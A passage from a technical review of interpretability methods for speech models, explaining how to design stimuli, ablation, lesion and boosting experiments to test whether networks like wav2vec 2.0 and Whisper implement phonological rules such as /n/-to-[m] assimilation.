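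After [t], the recogniser began to prefer the letter R at step 4, and after [s] only at step 6. To find where in the network this shift arises, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema compared the ambiguous sound with the two clear endpoints of its continuum:

sim(X, R) = 1 − D(X, R) / (D(X, R) + D(X, L))

X is the model's vector for the ambiguous sound, averaged over its frames. R and L are the vectors for the clear [r] and [l], and D is the cosine distance, which measures how much two vectors differ in direction. The score is 1 if X matches the clear [r] and 0 if it matches the clear [l]. Scores after [t] and after [s] began to diverge around the fourth Transformer layer. They also diverged, but less strongly, in a purely self-supervised version.

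The researchers morphed each continuum separately and chose some alignment points by hand, so step 5 after [t] may not be exactly the same sound as step 5 after [s]. Such a mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the pattern did not appear in a network with random weights or in one trained on non-speech sounds. The letter preference is weaker evidence at some steps, where the model's top choice was neither L nor R. The researchers also did not intervene on the model, so the experiment cannot show which components cause the preference.

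A larger experiment on Mandarin tone had a different result for self-supervised training. After a syllable that ends on a high pitch, speakers start the low-falling Tone 3 higher than usual, so it resembles the high-falling Tone 4. Human listeners compensate for this. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, took two-syllable sequences from 40 speakers and resynthesised the second syllable's pitch in 14 steps between the two tones. The vectors of a purely self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 showed no compensation at any layer, and those of a version fine-tuned for recognition showed a weak effect. The researchers suggest that tone may be harder because pitch also depends on the speaker, the intonation and the surrounding consonants.

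Their design is a useful model for rule experiments because it is large, with about 13,700 continua and 192,000 recordings. A trained network gives the same response each time it receives the same file, so repeating a trial adds no information, and variation has to come from more words and more speakers.

Kirby and colleagues also presented the test syllables alone, as a neutral baseline, but their probes failed on them. With the fine-tuned model, the probes classified most of these syllables as Tone 4, regardless of pitch. The researchers had trained the probes on syllables from whole utterances, so the isolated syllables were unlike the training data. For the same reason, "clea[m]" on its own would be a poor baseline for assimilation, and a full phrase with a different next word would be better.

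### Three conditions for a rule

Testing whether a speech recogniser uses a rule requires a recording with the changed sound in a context that triggers the rule ("clea[m] pan"), one with the same changed sound in a context that doesn't ("clea[m] spoon"), and a control with the sound unchanged ("clea[n] fork"). Pouw and colleagues' sentences include all three.

The control shows whether the recogniser can transcribe the word at all. Comparing "pan" with "spoon" then separates the rule from a general tendency to write *n*. Such a tendency is plausible because Gessinger and colleagues found that the probes recovered [n] better than [m], [l] or [r]. One explanation they offer is that [n] is the most frequent consonant in conversational English. A recogniser that defaults to *n* when the evidence is poor would restore many assimilated /n/s without any rule, but it would also do so before "spoon".

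A minimal pair can also keep the sound and context the same and vary the underlying form. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) contrasts the final [z] of "daughters", a plural ending, with the final [z] of "haze", which is part of the stem. The equivalent for assimilation would be "clea[m] pan" against "cream pan", where [m] comes before [p] in both phrases but is underlyingly /n/ in "clean" and /m/ in "cream".

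### Invented words and familiar phrases

Invented words rule out lexical compensation, such as correcting "cleam" to "clean" from vocabulary alone. Gessinger and colleagues paired 30 words with 30 pseudowords, which follow the sound patterns of English but mean nothing. For example, "taxonomy" and "nastonomy" share their stress pattern and last two syllables, so the critical [m] has the same neighbours in both. In wav2vec 2.0, the odds that a probe correctly identified the consonant's place of articulation were about 1.8 times as high in words as in pseudowords, and about 2.5 times as high for manner. Whisper's encoder showed no such difference. At least for wav2vec 2.0, an effect of vocabulary may therefore be mistaken for evidence of the rule if a test uses only real words.

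Invented words can differ from real ones in how English they sound. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (Ku and Pierrehumbert, 2026) examined a standard test that asks models to prefer a real word to an invented one. In 70.3% of the pairs, the real word also had more probable sound sequences, so a model could often pick it without knowing any words.

To remove this cue, they scored each candidate by how predictable its sounds are:

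S(w) = Σ log P(sound | the two sounds before it)

They estimated the probabilities from a dictionary in which each word counts once, and matched most real and invented words to within two units of S. They rejected any candidate whose spelling or pronunciation occurred in the training data. Checking the pronunciation is essential because an oddly spelled candidate can sound like an ordinary word. For assimilation, the changed form needs the same check, because "dreen" is not a word but its assimilated form sounds like "dream".

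Ku and Pierrehumbert then built 2,000 pairs in which the invented word had more probable sounds than the real one. They had trained their models on text or strings of phonetic symbols, not audio. The models had chosen the real word in 77 to 82% of the matched pairs whose real words spanned several tokens, but they chose it in only 40 to 51% of the reversed pairs, so much of their apparent knowledge of words was familiarity with sound sequences.

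The frequency of whole phrases can also make a model appear to follow a rule. If the triggering phrases in a test are the more common ones, a model that has memorised common phrases will restore the /n/ more often before [p] than before [s], as the rule predicts. Pouw and colleagues counted how often their phrases occurred in the transcripts used to fine-tune wav2vec 2.0. The count correlated at 0.40 with the probability that the model gave to the underlying consonant, so phrase frequency could explain some of the model's behaviour but not all of it. "Clean pan" never occurred in the transcripts, yet the model restored its /n/.

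In a stricter test, phrase frequency and the rule would predict opposite results, much as sound sequences and the rule do in the reversed pairs. "Own plan" occurred 31 times in those transcripts and "own choice" 160 times, so phrase frequency favours restoring the /n/ of "ow[m]" before "choice", whereas the rule favours restoring it before "plan".

### Finding the frames that hold the sound

To intervene on the [m], the experimenter must know which frames contain it. A forced alignment program can estimate where each sound or word begins by matching a known transcript to the audio. Kirby and colleagues used this method to find syllable boundaries. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema marked the start and end of each [l] and [r] by hand, which is practical for a small set of recordings.

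Pouw and colleagues located the consonant by taking the frame at which the recogniser wrote *n* or *m*. For some interventions, they added the three frames on either side. Those seven frames span 145 milliseconds, so for an 80-millisecond consonant they also include parts of the neighbouring sounds. The method is convenient, but CTC training allows a letter to appear slightly before or after its sound. The chosen frame could also move if an intervention changes the output. It is safer to fix the frames from the audio before intervening.

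Differences in length are another problem. If the [m] lasts 80 milliseconds in one recording and 100 in the other, it fills about four frames in the first and five in the second. Averaging over the frames solves this for a probe, which takes a single vector, but it works less well for activation patching, because writing the same average into every frame erases how the sound changes over time. One alternative is to count frames backwards from the boundary with the next consonant and leave alone the extra frame at the start of the [m]. Time-stretching the shorter sound makes the counts equal but changes the speaking rate.

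Pouw and colleagues padded every recording of their "run" and "rum" sentences to eight seconds with background silence from the recording location, with 150 milliseconds at the end and the rest at the start. This gives all files the same number of frames, but the critical consonants line up only if the words after them have the same duration.

Shifting one recording by even 10 milliseconds matters, because each frame then covers a slightly different stretch of sound. Frames in wav2vec 2.0 start every 320 samples, so an experimenter who adds or removes silence before the critical sound should keep that sound at the same position relative to the frame starts in both files. Spliced files are easy to align because their audio already matches up to the join, and only one or two frames contain audio from both sides of it.

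### A stimulus list for one rule

Suppose the rule to test is that /n/ becomes [m] before a lip sound. The word after the /n/ can be "pea", "tea" or "key", which differ only in their first consonant. The /n/ becomes [m] before [p], stays the same before [t], and becomes [ŋ] before [k]. An [m] before "key" therefore tests whether the recogniser requires the two consonants to have the same place of articulation.

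The target is an invented word, "pleen", whose changed form, "pleem", is not an English word either. "Skeen" would not work because its changed form sounds like "scheme". A speaker records "She wrote pleen here" and "She wrote pleem here", and the experimenter cuts each recording just before the [h]. The same speaker records "pea today", "tea today" and "key today", each after a pause. Joining the two beginnings to the three endings gives six files. All three endings start with a stop, which begins with a short silence while the mouth is closed, so the experimenter can make that silence the same length in every file.

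An invented word has no correct spelling, and "pleem pea" would be a perfectly good transcript of "plee[m] pea". The experimenter therefore compares probabilities instead of counting errors:

L = log(P(*n*) / P(*m*))

A higher L means a stronger preference for *n* at the critical frames. The difference L("plee[m] pea") − L("plee[m] tea") measures the rule.

| Recording | Condition | L if the recogniser uses the rule |
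|---|---|---|
| "plee[m] pea" | Triggering | Higher than before "tea" or "key" |
| "plee[m] tea" | Non-triggering, same changed sound | Low |
| "plee[m] key" | Non-triggering for [m] | Low |
| "plee[n] pea" | Unchanged control | High |
| "plee[n] tea" | Unchanged control | High |
| "plee[n] key" | Unchanged control | High |

Twenty such words from four speakers would make 480 recordings. A matching set with real words such as "clean" would show how much vocabulary contributes. If a clear [m] keeps L so low that the next word has no visible effect, the experimenter can replace the [m] with intermediate sounds from a continuum between [n] and [m].

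## Removing a component to test whether the rule needs it

A lesion experiment runs the same recordings through a model twice, once intact and once without one component's contribution. For the "pleen" recordings, the size of the rule's effect is

D = L("plee[m] pea") − L("plee[m] tea")

If the recogniser needs the component to undo assimilation, removing it should bring D close to zero. The preference for *n* in the "plee[n]" recordings should stay high, and the recogniser should still get the surrounding words right.

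Later layers still need a value where the component's output used to be, so the experimenter has to supply one. The choice can strongly affect the result.

### What to put in the component's place

Let a(x) be the component's activity on recording x, and a′ the value that replaces it. The three common choices are:

zero ablation: a′ = 0

mean ablation: a′ = the average of a(x′) over a reference set of recordings

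resample ablation: a′ = a(x′) for one recording x′, drawn at random from the reference set

None of these values depends on x, but the choice affects what information remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set, so anything common to all the reference recordings remains.

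The outcome of testing a phonological rule can therefore depend on the reference set. Suppose a component in a speech generator outputs 6 when the next consonant is a lip sound and 2 otherwise, and later layers turn /n/ into [m] whenever this value is above 5.

| Ablation (invented figures) | Value in place | "clean pan" | "clean spoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 before [p], 2 before [s] | [m] | [n] |
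| Zero | 0 | [n] | [n] |
| Mean over equal numbers of both phrase types | 4 | [n] | [n] |
| Mean over triggering phrases only | 6 | [m] | [m] |
| Resample from equal numbers of both types | 6 or 2 | [m] half the time | [m] half the time |

If the reference set contains only triggering phrases, the rule still applies in "clean pan" after the lesion and wrongly applies in "clean spoon" too. Resampling produces both under-application and over-application, which looks like general damage, so the experimenter has to count unrelated errors to tell the two apart. If later layers switched to [m] at a value of 3 instead of 5, even the balanced mean would give [m] in both phrases. The experimenter therefore has to work out which errors to expect from the chosen replacement.

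Zeroing gives the expected result in this example, but later layers have never received a 0 from this component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why that is risky. All components write to the same residual stream, so zeroing one that is irrelevant to the task can push later components that the task does need outside their normal range. A mean is usually closer to normal activity, although the 4 in the table doesn't occur in any real phrase either. A resampled value does occur in a real phrase, but it may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from the recording.

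Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement, such as a value of 6 that signals a lip sound in "clean spoon". To minimize spoofing, they start from the mean and use gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the ablated model's output as close as possible to the intact model's. No constant carries information about the input, so any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond what this constant causes must come from spoofing.

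In a comparison on GPT-2, using sentences in which the model has to pick the right one of two names, replacing the median component's output with the best constant (the one that does the least damage) did only 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as using a resampled value. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore an artefact of using zero. However, the best constant has to be chosen on a balanced set of phrases, some that trigger the rule and some that don't. If all the phrases triggered the rule, the search would settle on a value that keeps the rule switched on, and the ablation would seem to have no effect.

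In a speech model, a component has a separate value for every frame, so researchers must also choose which frames to average over. An average over whole recordings mixes nasals with vowels and pauses. To ablate the component in the frames of the [m], it makes more sense to average over the frames of other nasals.

The experimenter can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone:

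h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here h is the activation vector, and v̂ is a vector of length 1 along the direction being removed. The product h·v̂ measures how far h extends in that direction, and the subtraction reduces this to zero. A common choice for v̂ is the difference between the average activity in two conditions, such as nasals before lip sounds and nasals before other consonants, scaled to length 1. The method assumes that the model encodes the property along one line and that zero is a neutral point on that line. If zero is not neutral, the experimenter can instead move h to the average position m on the line, with h′ = h − (h·v̂ − m)v̂. In either case, transcribing the [p] of "pan" may depend on the same direction, so the test should also check the spelling of the next word.

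Removing random directions is an essential control, as *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows for text models. The researchers first lesioned attention heads until the models' stories and instructions resembled those of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They then took the difference between a model's average activity on transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, and removed that direction from the lesioned models. The output no longer resembled the targeted aphasia in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of those 53 outputs were gibberish, and removing a random direction had the same effect in 50 or 51 cases. The result is therefore weak evidence that the direction carried the disorder.

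### Neurons, heads, layers and weights

Neurons are the smallest components that researchers usually remove. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied a general audio encoder trained without labels. They counted how often each of its 36,864 neurons was active for each class of sound, and selected those that responded mainly to a few classes. They then set to zero the 22 selected neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech. A classifier that read the encoder's output became worse at recognising both emotions, while its accuracy on other emotions changed little. Zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

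This evidence comes from speech, but it concerns emotion rather than a phonological rule. The random neurons matched the targeted ones only in number. The selection favoured neurons that are often active for the two emotions, but many of the random neurons may already have been close to zero, and zeroing those would do little. A stricter control would draw random neurons with the same average activity from the same layers.

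Attention heads are natural targets for removal when testing assimilation, because they can link the [p] to the [m]. Removing a whole layer, or its entire MLP, takes out much more. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the size of the removed unit matters in five text models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task, they identified the most important heads and MLP blocks, and separately the most important neurons. They then compared the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own components with the accuracy it lost when they removed another task's components.

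Removing a task's own components lowered performance more than removing another task's, by only 0.7 percentage points when the components were heads and blocks but by 29.4 points when they were neurons. With a second method of identifying components, the differences were 5.4 and 26.8 points. In one model examined more closely, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task requires. Removing a whole block could therefore abolish assimilation without revealing anything about it.

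The neurons that matter often change from one example to the next. For the median model and task, only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the others, compared with 88.6% of the heads and blocks. This is a serious problem when testing for a phonological rule, which has to work for any word. If the neurons that restore the /n/ of "clean pan" have no effect on "own plan", they may store that phrase rather than the rule. It is therefore important to choose neurons using one set of words and test the effect of lesioning them on another.

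An experimenter can change the weights that produce activity instead of changing the activity itself. This alters the model for every frame and every recording, and makes it easy to vary the amount of damage. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, a search over heads produced the intended aphasia-like output in 38 of 42 settings, while a similar search over weights did so in 25. The researchers think this supports their hypothesis that selective head lesions are less likely to make the whole model break down.

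### Masking the heads of Whisper

The clearest experiment that disables a speech recogniser's attention heads one at a time concerns the text that Whisper produces when nobody is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city noises such as air conditioners and street music. The correct output is an empty transcript, but the model output text for 99.97% of the clips, and for more than half of the clips that text was "so".

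The researchers then masked the decoder's 20 self-attention heads one at a time. Each layer has 20 heads, and they seem to have masked the same-numbered head in every layer at once, since they treated heads this way in the later retraining. Heads in different layers do not share weights, so "head 1" in one layer may do something quite different from "head 1" in the next. The experiment therefore narrows the search only to groups of heads. Finding a single head responsible for assimilation would require masking one head in one layer at a time.

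Masking head 1 reduced the rate of invented text by more than 30 percentage points, and masking any of seven others reduced it by less. Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining 12 heads as robust to noise because masking them increased the rate. But the intact model left only about three clips blank, so masking could have added invented text to at most about three more.

The researchers also masked several heads together and measured the word error rate on ordinary speech. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

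| Heads masked | Noise clips with invented text | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that heads 1, 6 and 11 account for over 75% of the invented text. The table shows that these heads matter, but the effects of masking them are not additive. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than masking head 1 alone, and masking head 0 in addition to the best three made both measures worse.

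The word error rate helps to rule out the possibility that Whisper invented less text only because its decoder had stopped writing, since such a decoder would also fail on speech. With three heads masked, Whisper still recognised speech well, but its errors on clear speech rose by about two thirds, so these heads also help with normal transcription. The published combinations do not include three heads chosen at random, which would show how much of that increase comes from masking any three. When the researchers instead retrained only these heads, on 105 hours of noise with blank transcripts, invented text fell to 15.51% and the word error rate on clear speech was 2.19%, so most of the accuracy lost through masking was avoidable.

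### A large effect on the wrong thing

*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* reports a lesion that could be mistaken for the loss of a rule. The network works with phoneme symbols, not audio. Before any lesion, it repeated all the real words in the test and 97.25% of the invented ones. Setting any one unit to zero usually left it making errors on fewer than 20% of the words, but without unit 49 it failed on up to 80% of both real and invented words.

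Without unit 49, the network usually stopped its output too early, which suggests that the unit does something much simpler than hold the network's knowledge of English sound patterns. An experimenter who looked only at the error rate might miss this. "Framework" lost its last sound and "fishing" its last two, and longer words failed much more often than shorter ones. The network also kept one of its sound preferences, since it still made more errors on consonant clusters that break the usual order, in which sounds become more resonant towards the vowel. Removing unit 31 instead caused different errors, with sounds in the wrong order or replaced by others.

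The researchers trained ten more networks from different random starting points. In each, only two to four units had a large effect, and removing the most important one again made the output stop early. So an effect can be large and easy to replicate but unrelated to a rule.

Suppose a similar network also had to turn /n/ into [m] in "clean pan". After such a lesion, it might stop at "clea". This output would not raise the under-application rate, because it has no unchanged [n], but it would raise a simple count of wrong answers. If the output stopped one sound later, at "clean", it would contain an [n] but no [p] to trigger the change. The experimenter should exclude such outputs from the rate and report them separately. Triggering and non-triggering phrases should also be the same length, or early stopping will affect the longer set more and look selective.

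### Components that can replace one another

Backup components can also hide the effect of a lesion. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied rhyming in a small version of Llama 3.2, a text-only model. They prompted the model for words that rhyme with a given word and used activation patching to find the heads that influenced its answer. Rhyming depends on pronunciation, but it is not a phonological rule. One head in layer 12 had an effect of 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between two prompts. The next highest effect was 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

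Two heads in layer 14 had almost the same attention pattern as this head, which looks like the place where rhyming happens. The model lost its usual way of rhyming only when the researchers zeroed all three. Removing the heads one at a time, as in the Whisper experiment, would have suggested that none of them mattered.

Even lesioning all three heads did not clearly abolish rhyming. The model normally answered with a whole word as a single token. After the lesion, it typically wrote a first letter and then an ending, such as "l" followed by "ush" to rhyme with "plush", and only some of these answers were proper rhymes. The heads may be necessary for retrieving a rhyming word in one step, while other parts of the model can still build one from pieces. McLaughlin and colleagues do not report a lesion of three random heads for comparison.

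The same could happen with assimilation if several heads carry the identity of the next consonant. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because this version of Llama has 512 heads, which make more than 22 million groups of three. Here, the heads' similar attention patterns narrowed the search. In a speech model, one could look for heads that attend mostly to the [p] while updating the frames of the [m], then lesion them together and restore them one at a time.

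After restoring a head, the experimenter has to check that normal output has returned, not just that the error has gone. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, a median of 83% of the heads in a lesion each ended the targeted aphasia-like output when restored alone. But a classifier labelled only 13% of the resulting answers as healthy speech and 80% as gibberish.

### Selective effects

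To allow for the general cost of damage, Li and Subramani also lesion a random set of the same number and type of components, such as five heads and two MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy after random lesion − accuracy after targeted lesion) / intact accuracy

For the assimilation test, D can replace accuracy. If D is 2.0 in the intact recogniser, 1.8 after a random lesion and 0.4 after the targeted one, the score is (1.8 − 0.4) / 2.0 = 0.7. A single random set may be unusually harmless or harmful, so the experimenter should draw many sets and report the spread of the results.

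A positive score shows that the chosen components matter more than random ones, but not that they matter specifically for this behaviour. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing the chosen heads and blocks harmed performance more than removing random sets on most tasks, yet the chosen components were hardly more important to their own task than to the others. Addition was the exception. Removing the components unique to the addition set reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

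Hardy and Padó had the same difficulty with grammar in text models. In 59 of their 78 combinations of model and grammatical phenomenon, removing the targeted features from at least one layer made ungrammatical sentences significantly more probable than removing random features did. The probability of grammatical sentences stayed stable in at most 19 combinations.

The ablation was more selective for some phenomena than for others. For filler-gap dependencies, such as "What did she buy?", where "what" belongs after "buy", it raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences in GPT-2 by 0.59 and that of grammatical ones by 0.20. The first effect is almost three times as large as the second, whereas the two were nearly equal for subject-verb agreement. When Hardy and Padó removed only the single most promising feature, grammatical sentences were still mostly unstable, so removing too many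 features at once is unlikely to be the only reason for the side effects on grammatical sentences.

In a recogniser, the most informative unrelated tasks are close to the rule but don't depend on it. One is distinguishing "run" from "rum" before a vowel, where assimilation doesn't apply. If the lesion damages this ability, D may shrink only because the model can no longer tell [n] from [m]. Another is transcribing the [p] of "pea", which tests whether the model can still recognise the trigger. A third is compensating for a different rule. Word error rate on ordinary speech measures overall damage, but it could easily hide the loss of a single contrast.

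### Graded lesions and error profiles

A complete lesion gives only one point of comparison. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, varied the damage by setting a random fraction s of the weights in one matrix to zero:

W′ = W ⊙ M

M is a matrix the same size as W, with each entry 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies M and W entry by entry. The researchers set s to 25, 50, 75 and 100% for seven matrices in each layer of five text models. They collected 112,426 outputs, and another language model scored each for 21 symptoms from a test based on clinical descriptions of aphasia.

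Attention and MLP lesions caused symptoms at similar rates, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of outputs after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. The mix of symptoms was more informative. MLP lesions led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention lesions led to relatively more problems with fluency and the form of words. Missing endings and function words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and near-miss word forms were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the model. These "phonological" symptoms are spelling errors in text, as when one lesioned model named a cutting tool a "kneec", so they aren't direct evidence about sound rules.

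The effect on the profile was reliable on average but small. At the same lesion strength, the attention and MLP profiles differed by 3.73 percentage points on a distance measure that combines all 21 symptoms. Moving from one lesion strength to the next changed the profile by about as much, a median of 3.68 points. An experimenter who compared a severe lesion in one place with a mild one in another could therefore mistake a difference in strength for a difference in function. Given a single profile from a model it had not been trained on, a classifier identified the type of lesion correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

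Roll and colleagues tried to rule out lesion strength as the explanation by pairing attention and MLP lesions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by similar amounts. The median distance between the paired profiles was 28.3 points. This figure is much larger partly because it compares individual lesions, each scored on only 20 prompts, so it includes a good deal of chance variation. They also replaced weights with the average weight instead of zero, to check whether zero was misleading, and got similar results. This check is weak because the average was so close to zero that the two lesions were nearly identical.

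Partial lesions need several random masks, because the effect of a particular mask may reflect which weights it happened to remove. In one of the study's models, two masks of the same matrix changed simple features of the text, such as length and repetition, almost as much as lesions to different matrices did (distances of 2.42 and 2.51).

An experimenter can also lesion activity by degrees, by moving it part of the way to the reference mean:

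a′ = (1 − s)·a(x) + s·mean

If the component carries the rule, some values of s should increase under-application without increasing unrelated errors, whereas general damage should increase both together. The rates may change abruptly even when the component's influence fades smoothly. In the earlier example, the value in "clean pan" falls from 6 to 4 as s goes from 0 to 1, but the output switches from [m] to [n] when the value reaches 5 at s = 0.5. For a recogniser, D can show the gradual weakening before the spelling changes.

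## Strengthening a component to test whether it can drive the rule

If a component implements the assimilation rule, boosting it should make the model apply the rule where it doesn't belong. A generator might produce "clea[m] spoon", and a recogniser might transcribe "the rum smells" as "the run smells". Either result would show that boosting the component is sufficient to drive the rule, but only ablating it can test whether the component is necessary.

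### Three ways to boost

The experimenter can multiply a component's output, add a direction to the activation vector, or clamp the component to a fixed high value:

multiply: a′ = g·a(x), with g greater than 1

add: h′ = h + λv

clamp: a′ = c

Here a(x) is the component's activity on recording x, g is the gain, h is the activation vector, v is the direction, λ is the strength of the push, and c is the chosen value. To clamp a direction, the experimenter sets the vector's position along that direction to c, as the lesion formula set it to the average m: h′ = h − (h·v̂ − c)v̂.

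These boosts can have different effects on the same rule. Suppose a component in a recogniser outputs a = 1 when the sound after the nasal is a lip sound and a = 0 otherwise, and the recogniser's preference for *n* over *m* is L = 2a − 1.

| Boost (invented figures) | Component before "pea" and "tea" | L("plee[m] pea") | L("plee[m] tea") | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
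| Multiply by 3 | 3 and 0 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Add 2 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Clamp at 3 | 3 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Multiplying the component's value by three strengthens the rule before "pea" but can't switch it on before "tea", where the value is zero. An experimenter who looked only for over-application would miss this effect. Clamping removes the difference between "pea" and "tea", so D falls to zero, as it does after a lesion. L distinguishes the two outcomes because it is high for both recordings after clamping and low for both after setting the component to zero.

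Adding the direction raises L equally for both recordings, but a direction that merely favours the letter *n* would do the same. To check for this, the experimenter can apply the same boost to the first sound of "my". Assimilation changes the end of a word to suit the next word, so it could not have produced that [m]. If the recogniser then writes "ny", the boost favours *n* in general.

### Finding a useful strength

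A dose-response curve shows how the effect of a boost changes with its strength. The invented figures below are for a generator that produces 100 phrases like "my clean spoon" and 100 like "my cool spoon", which has no /n/ for the rule to change.

| Strength (invented figures) | [m] at the end of "clean" | [m] at the end of "cool" | Phrases with other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 4 of 200 |
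| 1 | 25 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 4 of 200 |
| 2 | 78 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 7 of 200 |
| 4 | 91 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 31 of 200 |
| 8 | 46 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 167 of 200 |

At strengths 1 and 2, the boost turns /n/ into [m] and does little else, as over-application should. At strength 4, it also turns the /l/ of "cool" into [m], so it has begun to favour [m] everywhere. At strength 8, most phrases contain other errors, so the [m]s are probably part of a general breakdown. The evidence for the rule therefore comes from the lower strengths, even though the over-application rate peaks at 4.

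Breakdown is harder to notice when the test offers only two answers. A recogniser that chose between *n* and *m* at random would restore an /n/ in half of the non-triggering recordings, giving an over-application rate of 50%. Negative strengths help to detect this, because pushing the component the other way should make the rule fail in "clean pan", whereas random answers would not depend on the direction of the push. At each strength, the experimenter should also push by the same distance in several random directions. The final strength should be chosen using words that are not in the test.

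The size of the change to the activation vector depends on both λ and the length of v. *Represented but Ignored* reports this size for two audio-language models, using the average difference between two classes of recording as v. At λ = 1, adding v moved the activation vector by 7.6 to 18.7% of its typical length. At λ = 8, the highest strength in the study, the added vector would be about 0.6 to 1.5 times as long as a typical activation vector. A change that large could easily take a model outside the range in which it works normally.

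### Forcing sounds out of a generator

Some of the earliest boosting experiments on a speech model used generative adversarial networks trained on raw recordings. *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations* (Beguš, 2022) summarises Beguš's earlier study of English aspiration, the puff of air after the "p" in "pit" but not in "spit". The generator learned from short recordings of English, some with a stop before a vowel and others with [s] before the stop. During training, each of its input numbers, called latent variables, lay between −1 and 1.

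To find the variables that control [s], Beguš generated many outputs, marked which ones contained an [s], and used regression to see which variables predicted it. Seven variables were the strongest predictors, although the difference between them and the rest was gradual. Setting one of these variables far outside its training range, for example to 4.5 or −4.5 depending on its sign, made [s] more frequent and louder. As he moved the variable back from the extreme, the hiss faded almost linearly.

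The first layer of these generators helps explain why values outside the training range can still produce recognisable sounds. As Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, point out, the layer computes a weighted sum:

F = b + z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z₁₀₀W₁₀₀

Each z is a latent variable, W is its set of 16,384 weights, and b is a constant. Raising one variable from 0.5 to 4.5 adds 4W to the layer's output. Clamping a latent variable therefore has the same effect as adding a direction in the first layer, one that the generator uses all the time.

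Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš took this further with a generator trained on nine words, including "water" and "greasy", each of which had its own input code. They passed each code's weights alone into the later layers, and each set produced its own word. The weights of the random variables did not produce recognisable words, even for the variables with the largest average weights. This is unusually direct evidence that a direction can produce a sound pattern almost by itself, although the experiment tested this for words rather than rules.

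Forcing an [s] into the output forces the aspiration rule's trigger, not the rule itself. If the generator has learned the rule, the stop after a forced [s] should lose its aspiration. Even without a boost, the generator doesn't follow the rule perfectly. In about 12% of outputs, the stop after [s] was aspirated, sometimes for longer than after any [s] in the training recordings. If the rule removes aspiration after [s], this is under-application. Children learning English make the same error. Some outputs also had an [s] with no stop after it, or two stops in a row, which never occurred in training.

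The 12% is the baseline for a boosting experiment. If the aspiration rate stays near 12% as the [s] gets stronger, the rule responds to the forced trigger as it does to an ordinary one. If the rate rises sharply, the boost may be adding hiss to the recording without engaging the rule.

Strengthening a component is more informative when the correct output differs from word to word. In a 2022 study, Beguš trained a generator on invented words with and without a prefix. The prefix followed vowel harmony, meaning that its vowel depended on the first vowel of the word, as in [ɹinu] and [ɛnɹinu] but [bɑlu] and [ɔmpʰɑlu]. The data also contained several consonant changes, such as [b] losing its voicing and becoming [pʰ] after the nasal. Beguš found that a single latent variable encodes the presence of the prefix, and that harmony can be observed in the output when the variable's value is changed.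 The variable can add a prefix, but something else has to determine whether its vowel is [ɛ] or [ɔ]. Beguš therefore describes the rule as an interaction between variables. The networks learned the consonant changes more easily than harmony, as did people trained on the same words.

Reduplication is similar, because the prefix copies part of the word and so has to change with it. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš describe an earlier experiment in which a generator was trained on words with and without a copied prefix, but some words appeared only without one. After training, the generator could produce the prefix for one of those words, so it had extended the pattern beyond the pairs in its training data. The success rate would also matter, because producing such an output occasionally is weaker evidence than producing it reliably.

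### Moving a sound feature or driving a rule

Assimilation changes where in the mouth a speaker makes the /n/. The feature directions found by Choi and colleagues show why a boost that changes this feature doesn't test the rule.

Their formula [d] − [t] + [p] ≈ [b] is about vectors, and they used similarity to test many such analogies. The calculated vector had to be closer to a real [b] than other sounds were, but not as close as another recording of [b]. On English recordings, 94% of the analogies passed in the last layer of HuBERT and 92% in the last layer of WavLM, another self-supervised encoder. In wav2vec 2.0, 61% passed at the best layer. With a standard description of the sound's spectrum, 19% passed. On recordings in 95 other languages, the pass rates were 45% for HuBERT, 93% for WavLM and 39% for wav2vec 2.0, although all three models were trained only on English.

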